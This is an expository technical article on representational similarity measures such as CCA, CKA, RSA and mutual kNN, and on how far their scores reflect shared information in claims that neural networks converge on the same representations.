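# Representational similarity measures as stand-ins for shared information in claims that networks converge

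## Convergence claims and the problem of measuring shared information

Representational similarity measures are statistics that compare the internal activity of two systems, such as two artificial neural networks or a network and a brain, as both respond to the same inputs. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science use these measures to ask whether systems that differ in design, training or biology come to represent the world in the same way. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "representational alignment" for the extent to which two systems' internal representations agree. This is distinct from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.

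Many claims based on these measures are about information, such as the claim that two networks have learned the same things or have the same concepts. Information has an exact mathematical definition, and researchers could in principle measure how much of it two networks share, but they seldom do. Instead, they report a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1, and treat it as a stand-in for shared information. Whether this is sound depends on what the score measures and what the claim requires.

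### Two claims of convergence

The broader of the two claims comes from AI alignment research. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system captures all the information that matters far away from it. For example, a gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Human compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as an empirical question and wrote that the tools to test it, including an efficient way to check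 whether a system has learned a particular abstraction, did not yet exist.

The other claim comes from machine learning. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training data, objectives and modalities, such as images or text. On their account, images and captions are projections of one underlying world, and larger models with more varied training recover more of it. But they add that touch can convey an object's shape and not its colour, so systems with different sensors may never reach identical representations. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, lists the paper among the outputs of the natural abstractions agenda.

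Alignment researchers care about both claims because people's goals concern things like trees, cars and other people, and an AI system can only pursue such goals as intended if something inside it corresponds to those concepts. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's programme, argues that if most advanced systems represented human values in a simple way, alignment would mainly mean pointing a system at that representation. The review adds that even if values are not among the shared abstractions, shared ordinary concepts would make systems easier to interpret. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may need to work harder to make AI systems use human concepts at all. One commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguished a "useful" version of the hypothesis, on which good low-dimensional summaries exist, from a "unique" version, on which people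 and machines end up with the same ones. The large gains for alignment come from the unique version, and the evidence for it has to come from comparing systems.

### Representations as matrices

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers made up of units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the previous layer. A layer's representation of an input is the list of its units' activations for that input. For n inputs and d units, these lists form the rows of an n × d matrix, where n is the sample size and d is the width of the representation. When two networks receive the same n inputs, the rows of their matrices correspond, because row 17 in each comes from the same input, but the columns do not.

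One reason is that the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 96 units has about 10^150 such orderings. A second reason is that a network can spread a feature over several units and still use it, because the next layer works with weighted sums of activations. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) therefore describes a group of neurons by the subspace that their activation vectors span, which contains everything that weighted sums of those neurons can produce.

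A small invented example shows what can go wrong. Two networks, each with two units, process four equally likely pictures. In both networks, the first unit codes shape. Network A's second unit codes colour, while network B's is a "parity" unit, which is 1 when exactly one of the shape and colour codes is 1.

| Picture | A: shape | A: colour | B: shape | B: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
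| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. Four equally likely pictures have an entropy of 2 bits, and colour alone has 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

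I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and invertibly re-coding either variable does not change it. In the example, the layers of A and B share 2 bits, the maximum possible, because each layer's pair of activations identifies the picture. Colour and B's parity unit share 0 bits, because one of the two pictures with parity 1 is red and the other is blue.

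Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the information X and Y share for someone who already knows Z. It can be higher or lower than the unconditional value. An observer who knows the shape can work out the colour from the parity, so colour and parity share 1 bit given shape. The shape units of A and B share 1 bit unconditionally, but 0 bits given the shape of the picture. Wentworth's idea of an abstraction is an example of the second case, in which the internal details of two distant systems share no information given the right summary.

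The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Processing Y can lose information about X but cannot add any. Each layer of a simple feed-forward network depends on the input only through the layer before it, so once a layer has discarded information about colour, no later layer can recover it. The same limit applies to any decoder attached to a layer.

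Mutual information is easy to compute for four pictures but hard to estimate from a few thousand inputs for real layers, which may have thousands of units. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue that if each dimension has range A and the joint distribution has detail down to a scale a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K samples, where K counts the dimensions of both variables together. Even if A/a is only 2, two layers of ten units need more than a million inputs, and two layers of a thousand units need a number with about 600 digits. Better algorithms do not fully remove the problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that a lower bound which holds with high confidence for every possible distribution will almost never exceed 2 ln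 N + 5 nats from N samples (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For 5,000 inputs that is about 32 bits, even if the true value is hundreds of bits. Estimators without such a guarantee can still do well in favourable cases. Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional synthetic data in which a small number of hidden variables carried all the dependence, and their method includes checks that flag failures. Convergence studies are partly meant to find out whether the layers of two networks depend on each other in such a simple way.

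### Matching single neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) estimated mutual information between individual pairs of neurons in *Convergent Learning*, an early study of convergence. They trained four networks on the ImageNet collection of photographs, all with the same architecture, derived from the image classifier AlexNet, and differing only in their random starting weights. The networks' accuracies were nearly identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, the researchers found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

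Some units had near-perfect counterparts, but 17% of units in the first layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. *Natural Abstractions* counts the unmatched features as evidence against strong versions of universality.

Correlation captures only linear dependence, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information. They estimated it from histograms of 60,000 sampled activations, using bins that each held 5% of a unit's values and an extra bin for values at or near zero. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. They called the results qualitatively the same and concluded that correlation adequately measured the similarity between two neurons.

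The conclusion is reasonable for pairs of neurons. If two activations follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which rises steadily with the size of ρ, from about 0.2 bits at a correlation of 0.5 to 2.8 bits at 0.99. Ranking pairs by the size of their correlation therefore gives the same order as ranking them by mutual information. Li and colleagues plotted the activations of several pairs and found simple relationships of roughly this kind. The evidence is limited because the mutual-information matches they display come from the first two layers, which have the fewest units without a partner.

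### Why the result does not extend to whole layers

Li and colleagues could make their check for pairs of neurons because the histogram for one pair is two-dimensional and has about 440 cells, which 60,000 samples can fill. They could not have repeated the check for whole layers by the same method, since a histogram over all 96 units of the first layer in both networks would have more than 10^250 cells.

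The information two layers share is also not the sum of the information shared by pairs of their units, a problem that more data would not solve. Network A's colour unit has zero correlation and zero mutual information with each of B's two units, although those two units together determine the colour. A search for single partners would find no counterpart in B to A's colour unit, whichever statistic it used, and so would miss information that the layers share. Redundancy produces the opposite error. If two networks each contained ten copies of a shape unit and nothing else, matching would find ten perfect pairs, although the layers would share only one bit.

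Correlations between whole layers, rather than single units, can detect features that a network spreads over several units, but they still depend on the form of the relationship. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested an estimator based on such correlations on ten-dimensional Gaussian data, where it is exact. When they cubed one of the variables, the estimate no longer tracked the true mutual information, which stayed the same because cubing is invertible.

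Li and colleagues also looked beyond one-to-one matches between units. They learned linear maps that predict each unit of one network from a few units of another, using an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. From the third layer upwards, the predictions were poor even when the map could use every unit, for reasons they said they did not fully understand. They concluded that networks learn common low-dimensional subspaces but different individual units within them. This changes what "the same representation" means, because two layers can count as alike even if none of their units match.

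### Four meanings of "the same representation"

Researchers use the phrase for at least four different claims:

- Same information: each representation determines the other, so their mutual information is as large as it can be.
- Same linearly readable information: whatever a weighted sum of units can recover from one representation, a weighted sum can recover from the other.
- Same geometry: the distances among inputs are the same in both, up to an overall change of scale.
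- Same role in computation: the later layers use both in the same way, so that one could replace the other without changing what the system does.

Networks A and B have the same information. Having the same information is a weak requirement, because any two layers meet it on a finite set of inputs if each gives every input a different activation vector, and layers of untrained networks can do that. A and B differ in what information can be read linearly. The colour unit in A gives the colour directly, while no weighted sum of shape and parity in B separates the red pictures from the blue ones.

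Matching geometry is an even stricter requirement. Suppose a third network is identical to A except that its colour activations are ten times larger and the weights applied to them are ten times smaller. A linear decoder can recover the same information from both networks. But in A the red circle is equally far from the red square and the blue circle, while in the third network it is ten times farther from the blue circle than from the red square. The two networks also compute the same outputs, so two layers can have different geometry and still do the same job once a simple rescaling connects them.

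The reverse happens if we copy A and set every connection leading out of the colour unit to zero. The layer's activations are still identical to A's, and so are its information, linear readability and geometry, but colour no longer affects anything the network does. Identical geometry guarantees the same linearly readable information, which guarantees the same information. Neither guarantee holds in reverse or when the match is only approximate, and none of these matches guarantees that a representation plays the same role in both networks.

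The two convergence claims draw on different items in this list. Wentworth hypothesises that different systems learn and use the same summaries, a claim about both information and role. Huh and colleagues state their conclusion in terms of a shared model of the events that generate the data. They also cite others' experiments that replace part of one network with part of another, and these bear on role. Their own measurements are of geometry. They characterise a representation by the similarities it assigns to pairs of inputs, and define alignment as how well two such sets of similarities agree. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that similarity methods like these leave open whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

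## How the similarity measures are computed

A similarity measure takes two matrices with matching rows and returns one number, so it must ignore many of the differences between them. An invariance of a measure is a change to a representation that leaves the score the same. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of these measures, that a measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by one of its invariances. The choice of measure therefore determines which representations count as the same.

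Mutual information stays the same under any invertible re-coding of a representation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that this makes it unhelpful for comparing networks. If all of a network's layers are invertible, the mutual information between any two of them equals the entropy of the input, so mutual information could not show which layers are alike. The measures researchers use instead change under some re-codings that leave the information intact.

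In the formulas below, X and Y are the two representations, each with n rows and with the mean of each column subtracted. X′ is the transpose of X, and ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm of a matrix M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of units. It has three steps:

1. Find weights w for the units of X and v for the units of Y that make the correlation between Xw and Yv as high as possible. This is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁.
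2. Find the next most correlated pair of weighted sums, on the condition that each is uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer. Continue until the narrower layer has no directions left.
3. Average the correlations, or their squares, to get a score between 0 and 1.

In practice, software finds all the correlations at once. As Morcos, Raghu and Bengio show in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), they are the singular values of

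Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2),

where Σ_XX and Σ_YY hold the covariances among the units within each layer and Σ_XY holds the covariances between the layers. Multiplying by the inverse square roots rescales each layer so that every direction has the same variance, a step known as whitening. After whitening, a direction along which activations barely vary counts as much as the direction along which they vary most.

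CCA therefore gives the same score after any invertible linear map of either layer, such as a rotation or a stretch along one direction. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (*SVCCA*, 2017) saw this as an advantage for neural networks, because the next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums, and its weights can undo such a map. The rescaled colour unit described earlier is an example.

Kornblith and colleagues argued against making similarity measures invariant to invertible linear transformations, which can change the scale of directions in a layer's activations. Training depends on that scale, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance, and networks with different starting weights tend to agree on those directions. A measure with this invariance also gives the same score to all layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs, provided no redundancy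 lowers their rank.

### SVCCA and PWCCA

Because CCA counts every direction equally, directions that hold mostly noise can pull the average down. Two variants try to fix this.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), the method of Raghu and colleagues, first applies a singular value decomposition to each layer and keeps just enough of the highest-variance directions to account for a fixed share of the total variance, usually 99%. It then runs CCA on those directions and averages the correlations. The threshold varies between studies, and Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe about 95% as typical in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. Raghu and colleagues presented SVCCA as unaffected by invertible linear maps, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that this is true only of maps that don't change which directions are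 kept.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), introduced by Morcos and colleagues, keeps all the directions and weights their correlations. Let hᵢ be the i-th weighted sum that CCA finds in X, scaled to unit length, and let xⱼ be the activations of the j-th unit of X. The weight and the score are

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| and PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

PWCCA averages the canonical correlations between two layers, X and Y, giving more weight to those whose weighted sums of X's neurons account for more of X's activity. The weights come from only one layer, so swapping the layers can change the score. For example, let s, c and e be independent features that each equal +1 or −1, and let X = (3s, c) and Y = (s, 3e). The canonical correlations are 1, for the shared feature s, and 0, so their plain average is 0.5. PWCCA gives 0.75 with weights from X, where s is the stronger feature, and 0.25 with weights from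 Y, where s is the weaker one.

Kornblith and colleagues show that PWCCA is closely related to linear regression. Squaring both the projections and the correlations turns the score into the share of X's variance that a linear prediction from Y explains. In this example, Y explains 90% of X's variance, while X explains 10% of Y's variance.

### Representational similarity analysis

CCA and its variants work directly on activation vectors. The other measures compare inputs with each other within each representation, then check whether the two sets of comparisons agree.

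Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) to do this for brain data. A brain scan records activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that have no obvious counterparts in another person's brain or in a computer model. According to the review *Representational geometry*, comparing activity patterns directly would require a mapping between the two sets of voxels or units, which is hard to establish and generally takes a separate experiment. RSA avoids the mapping:

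1. For each system, compute the dissimilarity between its responses to every pair of stimuli and store the results in an n × n representational dissimilarity matrix.
2. Take the n(n − 1)/2 entries on one side of the diagonal, since the matrix is symmetric and its diagonal is zero.
3. Correlate the two lists of entries.

In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, for instance, the stimuli were 96 images, half of which showed animate things. The dissimilarity of two images was 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the response patterns they produced. Each system therefore had a 96 × 96 dissimilarity matrix, which covered 4,560 distinct pairs of images.

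RSA leaves open which dissimilarity to use in step 1 and which correlation to use in step 3. The software toolbox *THINGSvision* offers Euclidean, correlation, cosine and Gaussian options for step 1. The two choices determine RSA's invariances. For example, rotating a representation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change the Pearson correlation between two response patterns, because that correlation subtracts each pattern's average over units, and the average depends on the axes. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the original version of RSA used Pearson correlation in step 1 and Spearman correlation in step 3. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so this version depends on the order of the dissimilarities but not on their sizes.

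### HSIC and centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares pairs of inputs, using similarities instead of dissimilarities. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs. The linear kernel is the dot product of their activation vectors, so the matrices K = XX′ and L = YY′ hold the similarities for the two representations. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how well these matrices agree:

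HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the matrix H = I − 11′/n centres K and L so that each row and column averages zero. The trace then equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the centred similarity in X times the centred similarity in Y. This sum is large if the pairs that are similar in one representation are also similar in the other.

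Kornblith and colleagues show that, for the linear kernel, HSIC also equals ‖Y′X‖²/(n − 1)², the sum of the squared covariances between each unit of X and each unit of Y. Comparing inputs therefore gives the same number as comparing units.

Statisticians designed HSIC as a test of independence. With a sufficiently flexible kernel, its true value is zero only if the two representations are independent, but Kornblith and colleagues stress that it does not estimate mutual information. With a linear kernel, a value of zero does not establish independence. In the earlier example of shapes and colours, the linear HSIC between one network's colour unit and the other's shape-and-parity layer is zero, although that layer determines the colour.

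Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies HSIC by 100, so CKA divides by each representation's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

With linear kernels this becomes

CKA = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖).

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes centred kernel alignment (CKA) as the cosine of the angle between the centred similarity matrices of two representations. It also notes that a centred form of representational similarity analysis (RSA) is equivalent to CKA.

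To see how CKA differs from CCA, write each representation in terms of its principal directions. Let uᵢ be the unit-length vector of the n inputs' positions along the i-th principal direction of X, and let λᵢ be proportional to the variance along it. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. If d is the width of the narrower layer, then

- mean squared canonical correlation = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / d
- linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)

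Both formulas add up the squared overlaps between directions, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances along the two directions. If two networks share two directions, and activations in both networks are ten times larger along the first than along the second, the first contributes 10,000 times as much to the numerator of CKA. Kornblith and colleagues intended this weighting because they thought low-variance directions matter less. CKA still includes those directions with small weights, whereas SVCCA drops them.

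Duplicating a unit has the same effect as scaling up its activation. Nine identical copies add as much to the similarity matrix as one unit with three times the activation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that, in general, scaling and duplication both reweight the parts of a representation that linear CKA compares. Storing something redundantly can therefore change a network's CKA with another network without adding any information.

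### Mutual kNN and CKNNA

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mutual kNN) uses far less of the similarity matrix. For each input, it finds the k most similar other inputs in each representation and counts how many appear in both lists. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two lists for input i, the score is

mutual kNN = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)|.

The gallery is the set of inputs searched for neighbours. Huh and colleagues set k to 10. They used galleries of 1,000 photographs to compare vision models with each other. To compare vision models with language models, they used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, giving the image to the vision model and its caption to the language model. In both cases, an input's neighbours are roughly the closest 1% of the gallery, and chance alone would produce an overlap of about 1%.

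They chose mutual kNN partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend towards alignment in their first attempts. They also argued that CKA is too strict because it requires models to agree on how dissimilar unrelated things are. It may not matter, for example, whether two models agree on the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), CKA and RSA depend on numerical relations among the representation vectors, while mutual kNN depends on which inputs are neighbours. Moving a neighbour closer or reordering the neighbours therefore has no effect on mutual kNN, as long as each input's list contains the same neighbours.

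Huh and colleagues also defined a hybrid, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA). It starts from the sum inside HSIC but keeps only the terms for pairs (i, j) in which j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both representations:

Align(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ a(i, j) K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ

CKNNA = Align(K, L) / √(Align(K, K) · Align(L, L)).

K̄ and L̄ are the centred similarity matrices, and a(i, j) is 1 for pairs included in the sum and 0 for all others. If every included term counted as 1, the sum would equal nk times mutual kNN. If k covers the whole gallery, the measure becomes a form of CKA. Varying k therefore shows whether two representations match better among close neighbours or across the whole gallery.

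### Which changes leave each score the same

The table shows how each measure responds to changes in one of the representations. A global measure uses all pairs of inputs, and a local one uses only close neighbours. Most entries follow the surveys of invariances by Kornblith and colleagues and by Klabunde and colleagues. The CKNNA entries follow from its formula.

| Measure | Invertible linear map | Rotation | Overall rescaling | Change in distances that keeps their order | Global or local |
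|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Can differ | Global |
| SVCCA | Same if the retained directions stay the same | Same | Same | Can differ | Global |
| PWCCA | Can differ | Can differ | Same | Can differ | Global |
| RSA, original version | Can differ | Can differ | Same | Same | Global |
| Linear HSIC | Can differ | Same | Differs | Can differ | Global |
| Linear CKA | Can differ | Same | Same | Can differ | Global |
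| Mutual kNN | Can differ | Same | Same | Same | Local |
| CKNNA | Can differ | Same | Same | Can differ | Local if k is small |

None of the scores has an invariance as broad as that of mutual information.

### A worked example with two bits

A small example shows how much the scores can differ from shared information. The inputs are the four equally likely combinations of two independent bits, s and c, each of which is +1 or −1. In both pairs, the first representation is X = (3s, c). Pair A compares it with Y = (s, 3c), and Pair B compares it with Y = (3s), a layer with one unit.

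| s | c | X | Y in Pair A | Y in Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | (3, −1) | (1, −3) | 3 |
| −1 | +1 | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) | −3 |

In Pair A, the input can be recovered exactly from either layer, so the layers' mutual information is 2 bits, the maximum. In Pair B, Y determines s but carries no information about c, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

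**CCA** gives an average correlation of 1 for both pairs. In Pair A, whitening turns both layers into (s, c), so both canonical correlations are 1. In Pair B, the narrower layer has one direction, so there is only one canonical correlation. It is 1 because that direction correlates perfectly with the first unit of X.

**Linear CKA.** The columns for s and c each have a sum of squares of 4, and their dot product is 0. In Pair A, X′X has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, Y′Y has 4 and 36, and Y′X has 12 and 12, with zeros elsewhere. Therefore

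- ‖Y′X‖² = 12² + 12² = 288
- ‖X′X‖ = ‖Y′Y‖ = √(36² + 4²) = √1312
- CKA = 288/1312 = 0.22

In Pair B, Y′X = (36, 0) and Y′Y = 36, so CKA = 36²/(√1312 × 36) = 0.99.

**Mutual kNN with k = 1.** In X, each input's nearest neighbour has the same s and the opposite c, at a distance of 2. In the Y of Pair A, the nearest neighbour has the same c and the opposite s, so it is never the same input as in X and the score is 0. In the Y of Pair B, inputs with the same s coincide, so every input has the same nearest neighbour as in X and the score is 1.

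| | Mutual information | Mean canonical correlation | Linear CKA | Mutual kNN (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 2 bits | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Pair B | 1 bit | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

CKA and mutual kNN rank the pairs in the opposite order to mutual information because they weigh directions by their variance, which mutual information does not. CCA does not distinguish the pairs. In X, s accounts for 90% of the variance and c for 10%, although each carries one bit. Replacing the factor 3 with a general factor a gives a CKA of 2a²/(a⁴ + 1) for Pair A. At a = 10 this is 0.02, even though the layers still share 2 bits. In Pair B, c accounts for so little of X's variance that its absence from Y barely lowers CKA.

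CCA does not weight directions by variance, but its score does not reflect the lost bit in Pair B because it averages over the narrower layer's directions. Dividing by the wider layer's two directions, as the eigenspace overlap score listed by Klabunde and colleagues does, would give 0.5. CCA also detects only linear relationships, so the shape-and-colour and shape-and-parity networks from the earlier example score 0.5, the average of their canonical correlations of 1 and 0, even though they share all their information.

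The SVCCA score for Pair A depends on the variance threshold. At 99%, SVCCA keeps both directions of each layer, and the score is 1. At 90%, it keeps only s from X and only c from Y, and the score falls to 0.

Weighting by variance can still be reasonable. In brain recordings, for example, a low-variance signal may be lost in measurement noise, so the recording carries less information about it. But in a network that computes its activations without noise, a small activation can carry as much information as a large one.

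### Variants that share a name

Two studies that report CKA may have computed different quantities. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, collected the CKA code from five research repositories and used 12 names to distinguish the versions. The versions differ in the kernel, the formula that estimates HSIC, and whether the result is the cosine or the angle. They gave different scores on the same synthetic data, which had 40 inputs and 20 features with varying amounts of added noise. In general, no simple rescaling converted one version into another, although the cosine and the angle can be computed from each other.

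The two-bit example shows how large the effect can be. The table below uses the linear kernel and the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between two inputs and σ is a bandwidth that the researcher sets.

| Version of CKA | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, standard estimator | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Linear, standard estimator, as an angle | 77° | 6° |
| Linear, reduced-bias estimator | −0.12 | 0.99 |
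| Linear, unbiased estimator | −0.32 | 0.99 |
| RBF, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| RBF, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| RBF, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The estimators differ mainly in how they treat the similarity of each input to itself. In Pair A, the four self-comparisons add 400 to the numerator of CKA and the comparisons between different inputs subtract 112, for a total of 288. The reduced-bias estimator removes the self-comparisons after centring, while the unbiased estimator removes them before centring and then corrects for the removal. The standard value is exact if the four inputs are the entire population of interest, but researchers usually treat their inputs as a sample from a larger population. In that case, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, the standard estimator can inflate the score.

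The bandwidth sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. With a very narrow bandwidth, each input is similar only to itself and to inputs that nearly coincide with it. Any two representations that keep all inputs well apart then look alike, as in Pair A. This reverses the ranking of the two pairs, so that it matches the ranking by mutual information. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments on trained networks, so this reversal may be rare in practice.

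How researchers set the bandwidth can also affect which transformations leave the score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues tie it to the median distance, so the score doesn't depend on overall scale. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) instead derives a single bandwidth from the distances in both representations, so rescaling only one representation can change the score.

Other measures have the same problem. For Pair A, RSA on squared Euclidean distances gives −0.32 with Pearson correlation and 0.5 with Spearman correlation. Huh and colleagues describe mutual kNN in an appendix table as the intersection of the neighbour lists divided by their union, but their formula divides the intersection by k. If two lists of ten share five inputs, the formula gives 0.50, while dividing by the union gives 0.33. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues treats division by the union as a separate measure.

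Studies can differ in how they arrange a layer's activations before applying any formula. A convolutional layer, common in image models, computes each of its features at many positions in the image. Raghu and colleagues treat the positions as extra inputs when they compare the same layer in two networks, and as extra units when they compare different layers. Morcos and colleagues average over positions in some of their experiments. These choices change n, d or both.

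Researchers must also choose which layers to compare. When comparing vision and language models, Huh and colleagues score every pair of layers and report the highest score. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) mainly reports the average over all pairs. The maximum favours models that agree strongly in at least one pair of layers, while the average also counts comparisons between early layers of one model and late layers of the other.

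Even so, different measures often agree about which systems are more alike. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured how similar people's brain responses to scenes were in each region, then repeated the analysis with other measures. Replacing Pearson with Spearman correlation in RSA left the pattern across regions almost unchanged (the two sets of results correlated at 0.99). CKA's results correlated with the original ones at 0.91, although CKA gave relatively higher scores to one visual region, the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, and lower scores to early visual areas. Huh and colleagues likewise found that most measures ranked pairs of vision models similarly, but their comparisons of vision models with language models depended more on the measure. Such agreement supports claims about which of two pairs is more alike, but a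 score of 0.6 can still mean different things in two studies that computed it differently.

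## What a similarity score implies about shared information

None of the similarity scores has all the invariances of mutual information, so a score indicates how much information two networks share only under further assumptions. Even the exact mutual information would not settle whether networks converge if they add no noise to their activations.

### Mutual information on a finite set of inputs

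Suppose a researcher compares two networks on n distinct inputs and treats each input as equally likely. If each network gives every input its own activation vector, a vector from either network identifies the input, and therefore the other network's vector. The mutual information between the two networks' vectors then equals the entropy of the inputs, log₂ n bits. For 1,024 images this is 10 bits, whether or not the networks have been trained.

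Networks normally give distinct inputs distinct vectors. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that this is true for all but a negligible set of weights if the activation functions are strictly increasing, such as the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent. It holds even for layers with few units, because activations can differ by arbitrarily small amounts and mutual information counts those differences.

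Mismatching the inputs does not change the mutual information either. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) notes that, for deterministic functions, mutual information stays the same under any random permutation of the input patterns. If a researcher paired network A's vector for each of the 1,024 images with network B's vector for some other image, and the pairing was one-to-one, the mutual information would still be 10 bits, but mutual kNN would fall to about chance.

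Some studies that estimated mutual information by sorting each unit's activations into bins reported that layers lose information about the input during training. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with 4,096 inputs, the estimates depended on the width of the bins, and with narrow bins they approached 12 bits, the entropy of the inputs. The true mutual information could not have changed during training. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimates had instead tracked a geometric property, how tightly a layer clusters inputs of the same class.

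If the inputs vary continuously, mutual information can be infinite, because an activation can carry a continuous value to unlimited precision. Goldfeld and colleagues and *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) both describe this case. Two layers share infinite information if a decoder could recover a continuous input from either one alone. Computers round activations, which keeps the mutual information finite but can make it depend on the number format.

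Brain recordings contain noise, so they carry a finite amount of information about the stimuli, and a small stimulus set also limits that amount. According to *Representational capacity of a set of independent neurons*, the information a group of neurons carries about p stimuli levels off at log₂ p bits as the group grows, and it reaches this ceiling sooner with less noise. For 96 images, the ceiling is 6.6 bits.

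### Adding noise or limiting the decoder

One remedy is to add noise to the activations. Goldfeld and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every hidden unit. When two inputs produce activation vectors that are close together relative to the noise, the noisy activations no longer distinguish them reliably, so the layer carries less information about the input. A little noise need not affect accuracy much. Convolutional networks trained to classify handwritten digits made an average of 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

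Mutual information depends on how much noise the researcher adds. Suppose one unit's activation is +3 or −3 with equal probability, and another's is +1 or −1. Without noise, each carries 1 bit. With noise of standard deviation 1, the larger unit carries about 0.99 bits and the smaller one about 0.49. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, both carry almost exactly 1 bit. Adding noise therefore makes mutual information sensitive to the scale of activations, so an invertible re-coding can change it.

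Goldfeld and colleagues' estimator of the information also needs fewer samples when there is more noise, so they sometimes used more noise than was best for a network's performance. Even so, the number of samples that any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of units. In one experiment, their theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, although they found that 4 million gave stable results.

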